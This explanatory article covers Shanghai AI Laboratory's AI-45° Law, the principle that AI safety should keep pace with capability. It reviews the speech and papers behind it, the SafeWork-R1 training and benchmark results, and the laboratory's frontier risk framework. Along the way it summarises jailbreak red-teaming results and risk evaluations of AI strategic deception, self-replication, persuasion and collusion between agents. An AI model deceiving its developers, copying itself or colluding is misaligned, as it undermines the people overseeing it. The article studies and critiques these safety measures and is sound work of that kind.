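# The AI-45° Law: Shanghai AI Laboratory's Principle That AI Safety Should Keep Pace with Capability

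## What does the AI-45° Law say, and where did it come from?

The AI-45° Law is the principle that the safety of AI systems should improve as fast as their capability. On a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, progress would follow a line rising at 45°. Zhou Bowen, a Chinese computer scientist, proposed the principle in Shanghai in July 2024. Its Chinese name, *pinghenglü*, means something like "law of balance". It is a norm for how AI should develop, not legislation or an observed trend like Moore's law, which describes the number of transistors on a chip. Zhou complained that AI development was not following the 45° line.

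Zhou directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in July 2020 as a "national-level new-type research institute". MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, counts the laboratory in its *Profile* among the state-backed institutes leading Chinese AI development and, increasingly, AI governance. Zhou came to it from industry. His Tsinghua University staff page, *Bowen Zhou*, lists fourteen years at IBM and four at the online retailer JD.com before he became the laboratory's director in April 2024, though MERICS dates the appointment to July.

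### The speech of July 2024

Zhou presented the law on 4 July 2024 at the plenary session of the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. That day's Xinmin Evening News, a Shanghai newspaper, covered the speech in *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* ("Making AI both 'smart' and trustworthy") (郜, 叶 and colleagues, 2024).

He began with public worries about AI. Data leaks, privacy and copyright came first, followed by forgery and disinformation, bias, the effect on jobs, and finally the loss of human control familiar from films. He said most of these harms were still potential, but he also pointed to the May 2023 open letter in which hundreds of AI scientists and public figures asked the world to give AI risk the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. He thought the worries had one root cause, an imbalance in AI development.

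To show the imbalance, he presented a chart with AI's technical capability on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical axis. He described capability as growing exponentially. For safety, he listed the usual techniques: red teaming (testers attack a model to find its faults), safety labels, guardrails that block bad outputs, and evaluations. He called this work scattered and fragmented, and said it comes too late, after the model already exists. He blamed safety's lag behind capability on a gap in investment, since capability research is more systematic and has more talent, commercial drive and computing power.

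郜 and colleagues give no figures for that gap or for the spending needed to close it. Other speakers at the conference did propose figures, according to Concordia AI (2024), a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and hosted a forum there the next day. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, proposed devoting 10% of AI research and development to safety, and Professor Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported one third. Zhou closed that forum, and in Concordia AI's summary he asked for balanced investment but gave no number. According to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026), he has since made much the same complaint in the official magazine of China's internet regulator, saying that companies build models first and add the guardrails later.

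As a remedy, Zhou's speech proposed a body of technology that puts safety first and still lets performance grow over the long term, which he named the 45° law. Over the long run, development should roughly follow the 45° line. Short-term swings are acceptable, but long spells below or above the line are not. 郜 and colleagues give one reason, that this would hinder development and industrial application, and in the Chinese sentence it comes straight after the clause about staying above the line. Xinhua Silk Road's *“AI-45° Law” balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), an English account from a service of the state news agency, applies the reason to both directions. That reading is defensible, since unsafe products lose customers too, but the Chinese word order suggests a narrower warning that too much safety relative to capability holds industry back.

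Zhou attached four requirements to the law: strong technology to drive it, optimisation across the whole development process, participation by many parties, and agile governance. The newspaper lists them without explanation. The second addresses his complaint most directly, because a developer who considers safety at every stage is no longer adding it at the end. At the forum on 5 July, Wang Yingchun, deputy director of the laboratory's governance research centre, described the law more simply. According to Concordia AI's summary, he said that capability and safety measures should advance at a ratio of approximately 1:1.

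The speech's graph may have been based on an earlier American one. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese AI, says in a footnote that the speech followed an influential post by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The post had a similar graph, with dangerous capabilities on the horizontal axis and protective measures on the vertical. The essay does not name the post, but METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) fits the description and came out about nine months before the speech. The only evidence of influence is the resemblance and the timing.

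### The paper of December 2024

Five months after the speech, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu, Wang and Zhou, 2024) set out the idea more fully. It is a position paper, which argues for a view rather than reporting research results.

The paper's term "crippled AI" echoes the limp described in the speech. Yang and colleagues find shortcomings in each of the existing safety tools. Red teaming uncovers particular weaknesses but cannot cover every threat. People can tamper with watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. Guardrails make a system less flexible and less useful, and evaluations lack a theory to explain what a good score means. A method that protects an image-recognition model from hostile inputs is also hard to adapt to speech or text. The paper describes all these approaches as reactive, because developers act only after the model exists and someone has found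 a weakness.

Their statement of the law is stricter than Zhou's in one way, because they write that capability and safety should ideally improve "at the same rate". But they do not require strict adherence to the line, and they accept some flexibility "within a defined range" without specifying how wide that range is.

On the 45° line, safety (*S*) equals capability (*C*). If both grow at the same rate, as the phrase about rates describes, the difference *C* − *S* never changes. A field that starts on the line therefore stays on it, but a field that starts below it, where Yang and colleagues believe AI is, never reaches it. Safety has to improve faster than capability for a time to close the gap. Zhou's July version handles this better because it rules out long periods below the line, so a field that has fallen behind must catch up. Wang's 1:1 ratio could be read either way. All of this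 assumes that safety and capability can be measured in a common unit, which neither the speech nor the paper supplies.

The paper also adds two warning lines that are absent from the newspaper's account of the speech. The red line marks catastrophic and irreversible outcomes. Yang and colleagues take its content from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, lists five red lines: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception of a system's own designers or regulators. (The statement also calls for developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.) Yang and colleagues show these five as a region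 at the lower right of the 45° chart, where capability is high and safety is low.

Moving the red lines onto the chart changes what they mean. Under the Beijing statement, no AI system should be *able* to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss, even if it has good safeguards. On the chart, the red line is a region below a diagonal, so whether a system crosses it depends on its safety relative to its capability. A system that could carry out such an attack but had enough safety to match would sit on the 45° line, well outside the red region. One could reconcile the two versions by counting a very reliable refusal as a kind of inability, but Yang and colleagues do not make that argument.

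The yellow line is an early warning, which a system crosses before it reaches the red line. Below it a model needs only basic testing, and above it a model needs more rigorous assurance. This follows another IDAIS text almost word for word, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which came from a September meeting in Venice where Zhou gave a talk. The statement proposes "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may cross or come close to a red line, with limited testing below them and stricter assurance above. The paper added the colour. The geometry is again awkward, because a threshold on capability alone would be a vertical line on the chart, while Yang and colleagues draw their yellow line as part of the area under the diagonal. In its risk framework of July 2025, the laboratory reworked both lines into zones.

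Both the Venice statement and the paper present these thresholds as building on responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits itself in advance to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Yang and colleagues cite the one from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. In the version then current, which Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes, the company names specific abilities and the safeguards that each one triggers. A model that can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a biological or nuclear weapon, for example, requires tighter security around the model's weights and closer monitoring of its use. Anthropic also promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The paper's passage on the yellow line takes over the thresholds and the stronger safeguards.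 It does not take over the promise, and nothing in it tells a developer to stop. (Anthropic has since rewritten its policy more than once. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1, took effect in April of that year.)

### The Causal Ladder

In the speech, Zhou also sketched a technical route for keeping safety in step with capability, while allowing that there might be others. The paper develops it as the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The name is a tribute to Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning about probability and cause. Pearl's "ladder of causation" sorts questions into three rungs. The lowest is association, such as whether patients who take a drug recover more often. The next is intervention, such as what will happen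 if we give the drug to more people. The highest concerns counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Data sufficient to answer a question on one rung are not, in general, sufficient to answer the questions above it.

Yang and colleagues pair each rung with a layer of safety techniques. The bottom layer, the Approximate Alignment Layer, corresponds to association, and its techniques fit a model to examples of human values. In supervised fine-tuning, for instance, developers give the model question-and-answer pairs they approve of, and it learns which answers go with which questions.

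The Intervenable Layer corresponds to Pearl's rung of intervention. It is meant to let people follow a model's reasoning step by step, check it and change it while it runs. Mechanistic interpretability is the example that fits the rung best, because researchers alter a feature or a weight inside the network and watch how the behaviour changes. Yang and colleagues also place reinforcement learning from human feedback in this layer. In that method, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer.

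The top layer, the Reflectable Layer, deals with counterfactuals. A system at this level would examine its own decisions and work out what would have happened had it chosen differently. One technique is a world model, an internal representation of the environment that the system uses to predict the consequences of an action before taking it. Another is "value reflection", in which the system keeps revising its understanding of what people value. Yang and colleagues also want several models to check one another in this way, so that one model's errors do not accumulate over a long chain of reasoning.

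The Logogram essay doubts that the framework sorts its entries well. Machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a model, is on the bottom layer and learning from human feedback is on the middle one, although both often amount to fine-tuning a model away from behaviour its developers dislike. Some entries, such as mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them), are more research goals than finished tools. The essay concludes that the framework points loosely to areas of research and is not a detailed plan.

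Zhou's speech gives a further reason to doubt that the rungs are sharply divided. According to 郜 and colleagues, he put the most advanced methods for aligning models with human *preferences* on the first stage. By December, five months later, the ladder's creators had moved the best known of those methods, learning from human feedback, to the second. The problem comes partly from the analogy with Pearl. His rungs divide questions by what it takes to answer them, but almost every training method intervenes on a model in some sense, so intervention does not clearly separate one method from another.

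The paper combines the ladder with five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. Each level builds on the one before. A system needs more of the Reflectable Layer at each higher level, starting with none for trustworthy perception and a little for trustworthy reasoning.

Yang and colleagues placed the models of their day, from GPT-3 onward, in this matrix. Open models such as Llama, Qwen and InternLM learn from text that their developers have filtered for safety and then go through supervised fine-tuning, which belongs to the Approximate Alignment Layer. Reinforcement learning with people in the loop moves a model into the Intervenable Layer. The paper places OpenAI's o1-preview highest, a September 2024 model that works through a long series of steps before it answers. Logogram reads the paper as putting it at least partly in the Reflectable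 Layer. In July Zhou had said that the field was mostly on the first stage, with some attempts at the second. The most advanced models therefore appeared to have moved up considerably in five months, partly because o1-preview had arrived and partly because techniques had been re-sorted. These placements don't measure safety, because they depend on the kind of technique behind a model, and a model that reflects at length can still reach a harmful answer.

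The paper reports no experiments, so it does not test whether a model higher on the ladder does less harm or whether the three layers together would bring AI back to the 45° line. Its authors leave validation to future work. The laboratory's best-known attempt at this is *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a paper on a model trained with the aim of improving safety and capability together.

### "Safety first" on a symmetrical line

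Zhou asked for a technology that puts safety first, but also warned against staying above the 45° line for long. These positions are in tension, because if safety comes first, it is odd to treat having more of it than the line requires as a fault.

The simplest way to reconcile "safety first" with the 45° line is to read "first" as advice for the present. Zhou thinks AI is far below the line, so putting safety first and returning to the line both mean moving talent and computing power toward safety. MERICS similarly read the speech as a call to rebalance investment. On this reading, safety takes priority only until it is level with capability.

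Safety work can also come first in order without exceeding capability work in amount. Xinhua Silk Road describes safety as a design principle that should run through all of development, and Zhou's requirement about the whole process suggests the same. A team could settle its safety requirements before it trained anything and still advance on both axes at equal speed. Priority in this sense would last, since it does not depend on the current state of the field. It would also be fairly modest, because it would not determine what to do when safety and capability compete for the same money.

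The paper allows a stronger reading, in which safety takes priority over capability. Yang and colleagues omit the warning against long periods above the diagonal from their statement of the law, and they draw both the yellow line and the red line below the diagonal, with no equivalents above it. The stakes are unequal even though the diagonal is symmetrical, because too much safety delays products and reduces sales, whereas too little may lead to an irreversible catastrophe. No developer can yet tell which side of the diagonal a model is on, so developers would do better to err on the side of more safety. This conclusion follows from the diagram, although Yang and colleagues do not include it in their statement of the law.

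Even so, Zhou's rule is weaker than a responsible scaling policy, which METR describes as aiming to keep protective measures "ahead of" dangerous capabilities. A company whose safeguards have run well ahead of its models for two years meets that aim, but under Zhou's rule it has spent too long above the line and ought to build faster. If a model turns out more dangerous than its developer expected, METR wants the developer to stop deploying or scaling until the protections improve. Zhou's rule tolerates a short-term dip below the line, and the newspaper's account of his speech does not specify how long a developer may go on running such a model before the safeguards catch up.

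## Can progress along the line be measured, and has any model followed it?

Checking a developer against the 45° line requires a score for safety and a score for capability. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published such scores in a September 2025 chart of leading models and for SafeWork-R1, a model it trained to improve on both at once. Both comparisons with the line depend on the choice of scale, because a 45° angle is meaningful only when safety and capability are measured on the same scale.

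### Why the angle depends on the units

A line at 45° rises by one unit of safety for every unit of capability. Suppose that over two years, the longest task an AI system can finish grows from 10 minutes to 100 and then to 1,000, while its safety grade from a panel of inspectors rises from 1 to 2 to 3. The angle of its path depends on the scale used for capability. In minutes, capability gains 990 units while safety gains 2, so the path rises at about 0.1°. In hours, it rises at about 7°. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts as one unit, it rises at exactly 45°.

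On a logarithmic axis, the path has the same angle whether time is measured in minutes or hours, but its height above the diagonal still depends on the unit. The system stays on the line throughout when time is measured in minutes, and almost two units above it when time is measured in hours. Somebody still has to decide how much safety a system needs once it can work alone for ten minutes, which is a judgement about risk that can't be read off the chart.

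Even with a common scale, requiring equal rates of progress is different from requiring equal levels. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system scores 80 out of 100 for capability and 40 for safety. If it gains 10 points on each, it moves at 45° and reaches 90 and 50, still 40 points apart. If "the same rate" means the same percentage, 10% growth on each takes it to 88 and 44, which widens the gap to 44 points. For the system to be on the diagonal when capability reaches 100, safety would have to gain 60 points while capability gained 20, a climb of about 72°.

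Another problem is that scores out of 100 have a ceiling. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead uses a measure with no upper limit, the cost of developing an attack that breaks a model's safeguards. For the weakest of the four models tested, this cost was $58. For the strongest two, FAR.AI found no universal attack and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. This cost could in principle keep rising alongside capability, but nobody has a way to convert between dollars and a score on a mathematics exam.

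### The laboratory's chart of the gap

The September 2025 chart appears in *R²AI*, a position paper by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) that Zhou co-wrote. It plots capability scores against safety scores for models from the major developers, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and the capability scores are much higher. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that safety has lagged far behind. They also restore the speech's warning about rising above the diagonal, which they write "may unnecessarily stall innovation".

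The data come from a website, aiben.ch. The paper does not explain what either score measures, which tests go into it, or why a 70 for safety should equal a 70 for capability, so the distance between a model and the diagonal has no clear meaning. The scores also may not be independent of the laboratory. Zicheng Zhang, who appears to lead the benchmark behind the site, lists the laboratory as an affiliation in *Large multimodal models evaluation*, a survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025).

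Gemini 2.5 Pro's position relative to the 45° line depends heavily on which tests are used. In the tables of *SafeWork-R1*, it averages 84.2% on five reasoning benchmarks and 81.6% on four safety benchmarks, which puts it 2.6 points below the line. On two benchmarks of human values, it averages 44.7%, about 40 points below the line. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, lists its average on HELM Safety, a Stanford suite of five safety tests, as 0.91 out of 1, which would put it about 7 points above the line. Its scores within HELM Safety also vary widely. It scores 0.65 on HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, and at least 0.96 on each of the other four tests.

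So AI may well be below the line, as Zhou believes, but this chart can't establish it.

### Do safety scores simply follow capability?

It is also unclear whether the two axes measure different things. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on dozens of models in *Safetywashing*. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's results on standard capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score, weighted to best separate strong models from weak ones. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then checked whether models with high capability scores also ranked high on each safety benchmark.

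Scores on two popular tests of alignment with human preferences correlated with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which scores answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean passing off such general improvement as progress in safety.

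If the safety test on a 45° chart mostly tracks capability, a developer can produce a diagonal line just by training bigger models. A low correlation between safety and capability scores rules this out, although Ren and colleagues caution that it does not make a benchmark good. Zhang and colleagues' survey further blurs the distinction between the two axes by listing safety as one of five dimensions of a model's *general capability*.

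*SafeWork-R1* reports scores for five rival and baseline models, which allow a rough version of the same check. Across these models, average reasoning performance has a rank correlation of 0.6 with the safety average and −0.5 with FLAMES, a Chinese-language test of values under adversarial questioning. Five models are far too few to settle anything, but the opposite signs are a reason not to treat "safety" as one quantity.

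*Measuring what matters*, a later Oxford Internet Institute review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found more basic faults. Only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models, and about half tested abstract qualities, such as "harmlessness", without clearly defining them.

### Safe by coevolution

R²AI also proposes a way to keep safety level with capability. Sun and colleagues divide safety research into two approaches. "Make AI Safe" adds protection after developers have built a model, through fine-tuning, red teaming and guardrails. "Make Safe AI" builds safety in from the start, for example through designs with formal guarantees. They consider the first brittle and think the second still struggles with unforeseen dangers. Their new version of the second, "safe-by-coevolution", is modelled on the immune system, which keeps learning from the pathogens it meets.

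Their design uses a fast model to filter inputs and outputs and a slower one to reason about hard cases. A "safety wind tunnel" tests both models, using an automated attacker to look for weaknesses and a verifier to mark the failures. New attacks from the outside world are added to these tests.

The argument that this could work indefinitely is a proof by induction. Let *M* be the safety margin, the set of conditions under which a system counts as safe, and let *A*ₜ be the system at step *t*.

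1. At some point developers build a system inside the margin, so *A*ₜ ∈ *M*.
2. For any system inside the margin, there is an upgrade process that produces a next version *A*ₜ₊₁ that is also inside it.
3. Every later version is therefore inside the margin.

The logic is valid, but the second step assumes nearly everything a sceptic would dispute. It has to hold for every upgrade, however capable the system has become, and even a small failure rate undermines the argument. If each upgrade had an independent 99% chance of preserving safety (an invented figure), the chance that a hundred upgrades would all preserve it would be about 37%.

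The proof also leaves out capability. *M* is a yes-or-no boundary and does not define a 45° line. An "upgrade" that changed nothing would satisfy step two, so the induction cannot show that safety and capability rise together.

Sun and colleagues expect some systems to leave the margin, so they add a reset-and-recover mechanism. When a system shows red-line behaviour or meets a danger beyond its safeguards, it stops progressing. The margin is then redefined, a verified checkpoint is built from parts of trusted earlier versions, and the induction restarts from there. This is a real addition, because Yang and colleagues had not told developers to stop. But it works only if someone notices the failure and the damage is reversible, and Sun and colleagues warn that the damage from a single catastrophic failure might not be. Each reset also means that step two was false for that system. Sun and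 colleagues report no experiments on any of this.

### How the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1

SafeWork-R1, from July 2025, is a practical test of coevolution. The laboratory built it by putting Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that handles text and images, through four stages of further training.

The first stage taught the model to reason at length, using worked solutions from stronger models. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and becomes more likely to give those that earn a high reward. This stage trained general ability alone at first, then safety, values and general ability together. The laboratory chose this order because models tended to lose the effects of safety training if the harder reasoning tasks came afterwards. The reward combined four scores, for attending to the relevant parts of an image, being helpful,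 using the right format and doing well on the particular task. The team also reworded unsafe questions to imitate jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

The third stage shortened the model's reasoning. Reasoning models often write out harmful material while thinking, even when the final answer is safe. On general tasks, the training algorithm sorted the model's attempts at each question by length and favoured the shorter half. In the fourth stage, the model learned to search for information and to state how confident it was. Across four search benchmarks, accuracy rose from 26% to 43%, and the share of answers that were wrong but confident fell from 43% to 8%. The drop in confident wrong answers, which isn't among the headline numbers, may be the most useful safety result in the paper.

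Three other models, called verifiers, supplied much of the reward. The safety verifier sorts answers into six classes, including "unsafe" and "unnecessary refusal". The value verifier learned from about 80,000 examples to judge whether an answer respects human values. The knowledge verifier penalizes lucky guesses, meaning correct answers given with low confidence.

By R²AI's definition, SafeWork-R1 looks more like "Make AI Safe" than "Make Safe AI", because the laboratory improved the safety of a model Alibaba had already finished. The laboratory could fairly reply that SafeWork-R1 learned safety and reasoning in the same training run, which is different from adding a filter afterwards.

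### The scores

The paper reports average gains over the base model of 46.54% on safety-related benchmarks and 13.45% on seven general ones. The individual results below are percentages, and higher scores are better. The comparison models are Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, all from mid-2025 or earlier.

| Benchmark | Base model | SafeWork-R1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench (attacks using images) | 70.4 | 92.0 | 82.1 |
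| MSSBench (requests in safe and unsafe scenes) | 53.8 | 74.8 | 70.5 |
| XSTest-Safe (harmless requests accepted) | 91.2 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| SIUO (safe inputs that invite unsafe answers) | 38.2 | 90.5 | 92.9 |
| FLAMES (values, in Chinese) | 39.1 | 65.3 | 38.1 |
| M³oralBench, moral judgement | 58.4 | 68.1 | 74.4 |
| M³oralBench, classification | 48.1 | 54.6 | 74.7 |
| M³oralBench, response | 75.7 | 70.9 | 86.8 |
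| MMMU (expert knowledge) | 67.2 | 70.9 | 82.0 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 74.8 | 76.1 | 83.0 |
| Olympiad (competition problems) | 40.4 | 59.9 | 81.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.5 | 59.6 | 86.9 |
| GAOKAO-MM (Chinese university entrance exam) | 73.1 | 78.2 | 87.2 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.3 | 74.9 | not given |

The headline gains are relative, so they look larger when the starting score is low. The SIUO score, for instance, more than doubled. If the laboratory averaged the percentage gain on each test, Olympiad accounts for about half of the general figure.

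The last row shows that instruction following, which users care about, fell by 11.4 points. This weakens the claim that safety improved without any loss of general ability. The paper describes the fall as "no significant drop" but reports no statistical test.

In red-teaming with single-message jailbreaks, 95.4% of SafeWork-R1's responses were harmless, compared with 79.4% for its base model and 95.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When attacks were spread over several messages, the figures were 90.2% for SafeWork-R1, 60.6% for the base model and 81.0% for Claude. But the judge was the laboratory's own safety verifier, which had also helped to train SafeWork-R1. Unlike the other two models, SafeWork-R1 had therefore been trained to score well with this judge. The paper partly acknowledges the problem, reporting that staff who read some of the dialogues found harmful content in answers that the verifier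 had not scored as very harmful.

The recipe also worked on other base models, which is decent evidence that the first result was not a quirk of one model. A small version, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, went from 50.1% to 88.3% on MM-SafetyBench and gained 6.3 points on MMMU. A version of InternVL3-78B went from 71.0% to 88.6% on MM-SafetyBench, while its MMMU and MathVista scores barely changed. For the text-only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, harmful responses on StrongReject, another test of unsafe requests, fell from 62.0% to 0.2%. That model lost about a point on GPQA Diamond and on a mathematics test, and gained 8.6 points on a coding test.

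### A climb of 74 degrees

The paper presents these results as "achieving the AI-45° Law", but the model's path is steeper than 45°. Dividing the headline safety gain of 46.54 by the capability gain of 13.45 gives a slope of about 3.5, or an angle of 74°. Measured in percentage points, the angle is 73° for the safety average and 63° for the value average. A model takes this sort of path when its safety is catching up with its capability, which is the right direction on Zhou's view of the field.

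Whether SafeWork-R1's base model lagged on safety depends on the test. It averaged 61.2% on reasoning and 63.4% on safety, which put it slightly above the 45° line, and SafeWork-R1 finished 20 points above the line. Taken at face value, the safety average would mean that the laboratory overshot its own line. On values, the model began 11 points below the line and finished 4 points below.

The experiment supports the claim that one course of post-training can raise both safety and capability scores. That counts against the view that every gain in safety must reduce capability. The experiment doesn't show that safety and capability help each other, because the paper has no comparison model that received the same reasoning training without the safety training. Such a model might have reasoned even better.

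The safety gains should also be discounted somewhat. The laboratory matched the risk categories in its verifier's training data to those in the evaluation benchmarks, which makes the tests less novel. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) found a separate problem in the part of MSSBench that the laboratory used, where unsafe images tend to be larger than safe ones. A rule that ignores the content and labels any image with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe is right 82.3% of the time, while SafeWork-R1 scored 74.8%. The scoring methods may differ, and nothing suggests that SafeWork-R1 exploited image size, but a test that can be passed by measuring images is weak evidence of judgement. On a corrected version that Barrios and Barrios released, the rule does no better than chance.

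Refusal may be an easier target than safety in general. The laboratory added a system that steers SafeWork-R1's answers as the model writes them. This raised the safety score on an internal test from 77.1 to 93.8 but helped much less with knowledge. The laboratory's explanation is that good responses to dangerous requests tend to converge on recognisable refusals, while good answers to factual questions vary a lot.

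The benchmarks in the table measure the catastrophic risks behind the red lines even less directly. Refusing harmful requests has some bearing on weapons and cyberattacks, where a person asks for help. It is weak evidence of whether a system would copy itself, seek power or deceive its developers, and none of the benchmarks gives a system an opportunity to do these things. The paper reports that SafeWork-R1 "never" used deceptive strategies, based on an analysis of its conversations with volunteers, 237 of whom supplied usable data. But those conversations were about topics such as discrimination, self-harm and fairness, and gave the model little reason to lie.

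## What does the law do in the laboratory's frontier risk framework?

Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, helping with weapons and copying themselves, under its separate Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The laboratory cites the AI-45° Law as guidance for this work. But its thresholds for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry are not derived from the 45° line, and a model can pass one of them while far below the line.

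The laboratory wrote the framework with Concordia AI and released it at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter about the conference, presents it as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models that covers risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) classes it as self-governance and as an example for other developers to adopt. The framework is voluntary, so a bad result stops a model only if the developer has chosen to follow it.

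The laboratory's web page for the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* sorts risks by source. Misuse comes from malicious people, loss of control from a model's tendency to undermine human control, accidents from operators' errors or a model's misjudgement, and systemic risks from a poor fit between the technology and existing institutions. The laboratory tests seven areas, none of which covers accidents: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents.

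For each area, the laboratory analyses the deployment environment (where the model runs and with what resources), the threat source (who or what would cause the harm) and the enabling capability (what the model would need to be able to do). In cyber offence, for example, the environment might be a network of hijacked computers, the threat source a criminal who wants to automate attacks, and the capability a mix of coding, reasoning and tool use. The laboratory uses this analysis to derive red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are specific scenarios that could lead to them.

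The lines divide models into three zones. The developer can deploy a green-zone model routinely, with continuous monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards and control deployment. In the red zone, it has to suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues state the red-zone rule less strongly, writing that crossing a red line "can trigger" restrictions.

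### Biological misuse, from red line to zone

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues quote one of the framework's biological red lines as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The laboratory's test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), uses nearly the same words to describe a threat scenario, which would make it a yellow line. The other two scenarios are making a known agent more harmful and designing a new one. Red and yellow lines presumably differ in degree, but for biology the laboratory gives numbers only for the yellow lines.

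It covers four kinds of user, from novices with basic equipment at home to organisations with hundreds of researchers. It divides an attack into six stages, from the first idea to amplifying the effects. One of the abilities it tests is troubleshooting laboratory work, because practical technique is often the main obstacle to building a weapon.

Two benchmarks measure this ability. BioLP-Bench contains 800 test cases made from laboratory procedures with deliberate errors, and the model has to find the mistake that would ruin the experiment. Human experts find it 38.4% of the time. ProtocolQA consists of multiple-choice questions about experiments that went wrong, and experts answer 79.0% correctly.

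The laboratory defines a model's safety score here as its average error rate. The yellow line is 41.3%, the average of the experts' error rates of 61.6% and 21.0%, and a model crosses it by scoring lower. OpenAI's o4-mini came closest, with a score of about 45%. It beat the experts by 6.7 points on BioLP-Bench but stayed on the green side of the line because it did worse than they did on ProtocolQA. However, the laboratory had made little effort to draw out the models' full abilities, and it suspects that with more effort some would already be past the line.

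A second yellow line, at 55%, covers hazardous knowledge. The safety score averages four numbers: the error rates on two knowledge tests and the refusal rates on two sets of dangerous requests. In scores calculated from the published results, only two of the 18 models exceeded 55%: Claude Sonnet 4, at 56.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in the group, at 63.6%. With its reasoning mode on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 89.9% of one set of requests and 95.6% of the other, well above the 80% the laboratory asks for, but it scored only 52.9% overall because its error rates on the knowledge tests were so low.

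These lines are rough. The expert score for one knowledge test comes from only two people, and the laboratory set the expert level for the other provisionally. The laboratory also cites earlier studies in which models that knew a lot of this material gave people no significant help beyond what they could find on the internet.

### The July 2025 results

The laboratory tested 18 models from seven developers, all available by 10 July 2025, and found that none had crossed a red line. The last column shows which areas the laboratory updated in version 1.5 of the report, in February 2026.

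| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | Updated in version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model past the yellow line | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model past the yellow line | Yes |
| Strategic deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | Yes |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow not ruled out for most | No |
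| Collusion | No zone given | No |

The result on red lines is tentative, at least for cyber offence. The laboratory says that current benchmarks are not comprehensive or realistic enough to evaluate that red line properly and that human experts should make the final judgement.

The cyber yellow lines have a different problem because the laboratory based its proposed lines on the same results it then judged by them. It set one at a safety score of 0.6 on CyBench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and the other at 0.5 on PACEbench, which tests whether a model can carry out an attack on its own. Every model scored above both lines. Most could solve only challenges that humans solve in under 11 minutes, and none completed an attack from start to finish. These results support a green rating for those models at that time, even if the exact placement of the lines is uncertain.

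The headline findings also don't treat uncertainty consistently. For cyber offence, the abstract states that no model crossed the yellow line, but the chapter adds that the laboratory can't rule out that one did. For biological knowledge, most models were on the wrong side of the proposed line, yet the abstract says only that a crossing can't be ruled out. Someone who read only the abstract would underestimate both risks.

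To test persuasion, the laboratory recruited 8,913 people to discuss topics such as nuclear energy and self-driving cars with one of ten models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 10, talked to a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated it again. Most models shifted opinions enough to be placed in the yellow zone. This is good evidence that the models are persuasive, but it is less clear that they are manipulative, because the test counts a person who changes their mind after hearing a good argument the same way as one who has been misled.

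The most important result for the law is that newer models had gradually lower safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. In these three areas, models are moving right and down on the law's chart, which is worse than the lag Zhou complained of in 2024.

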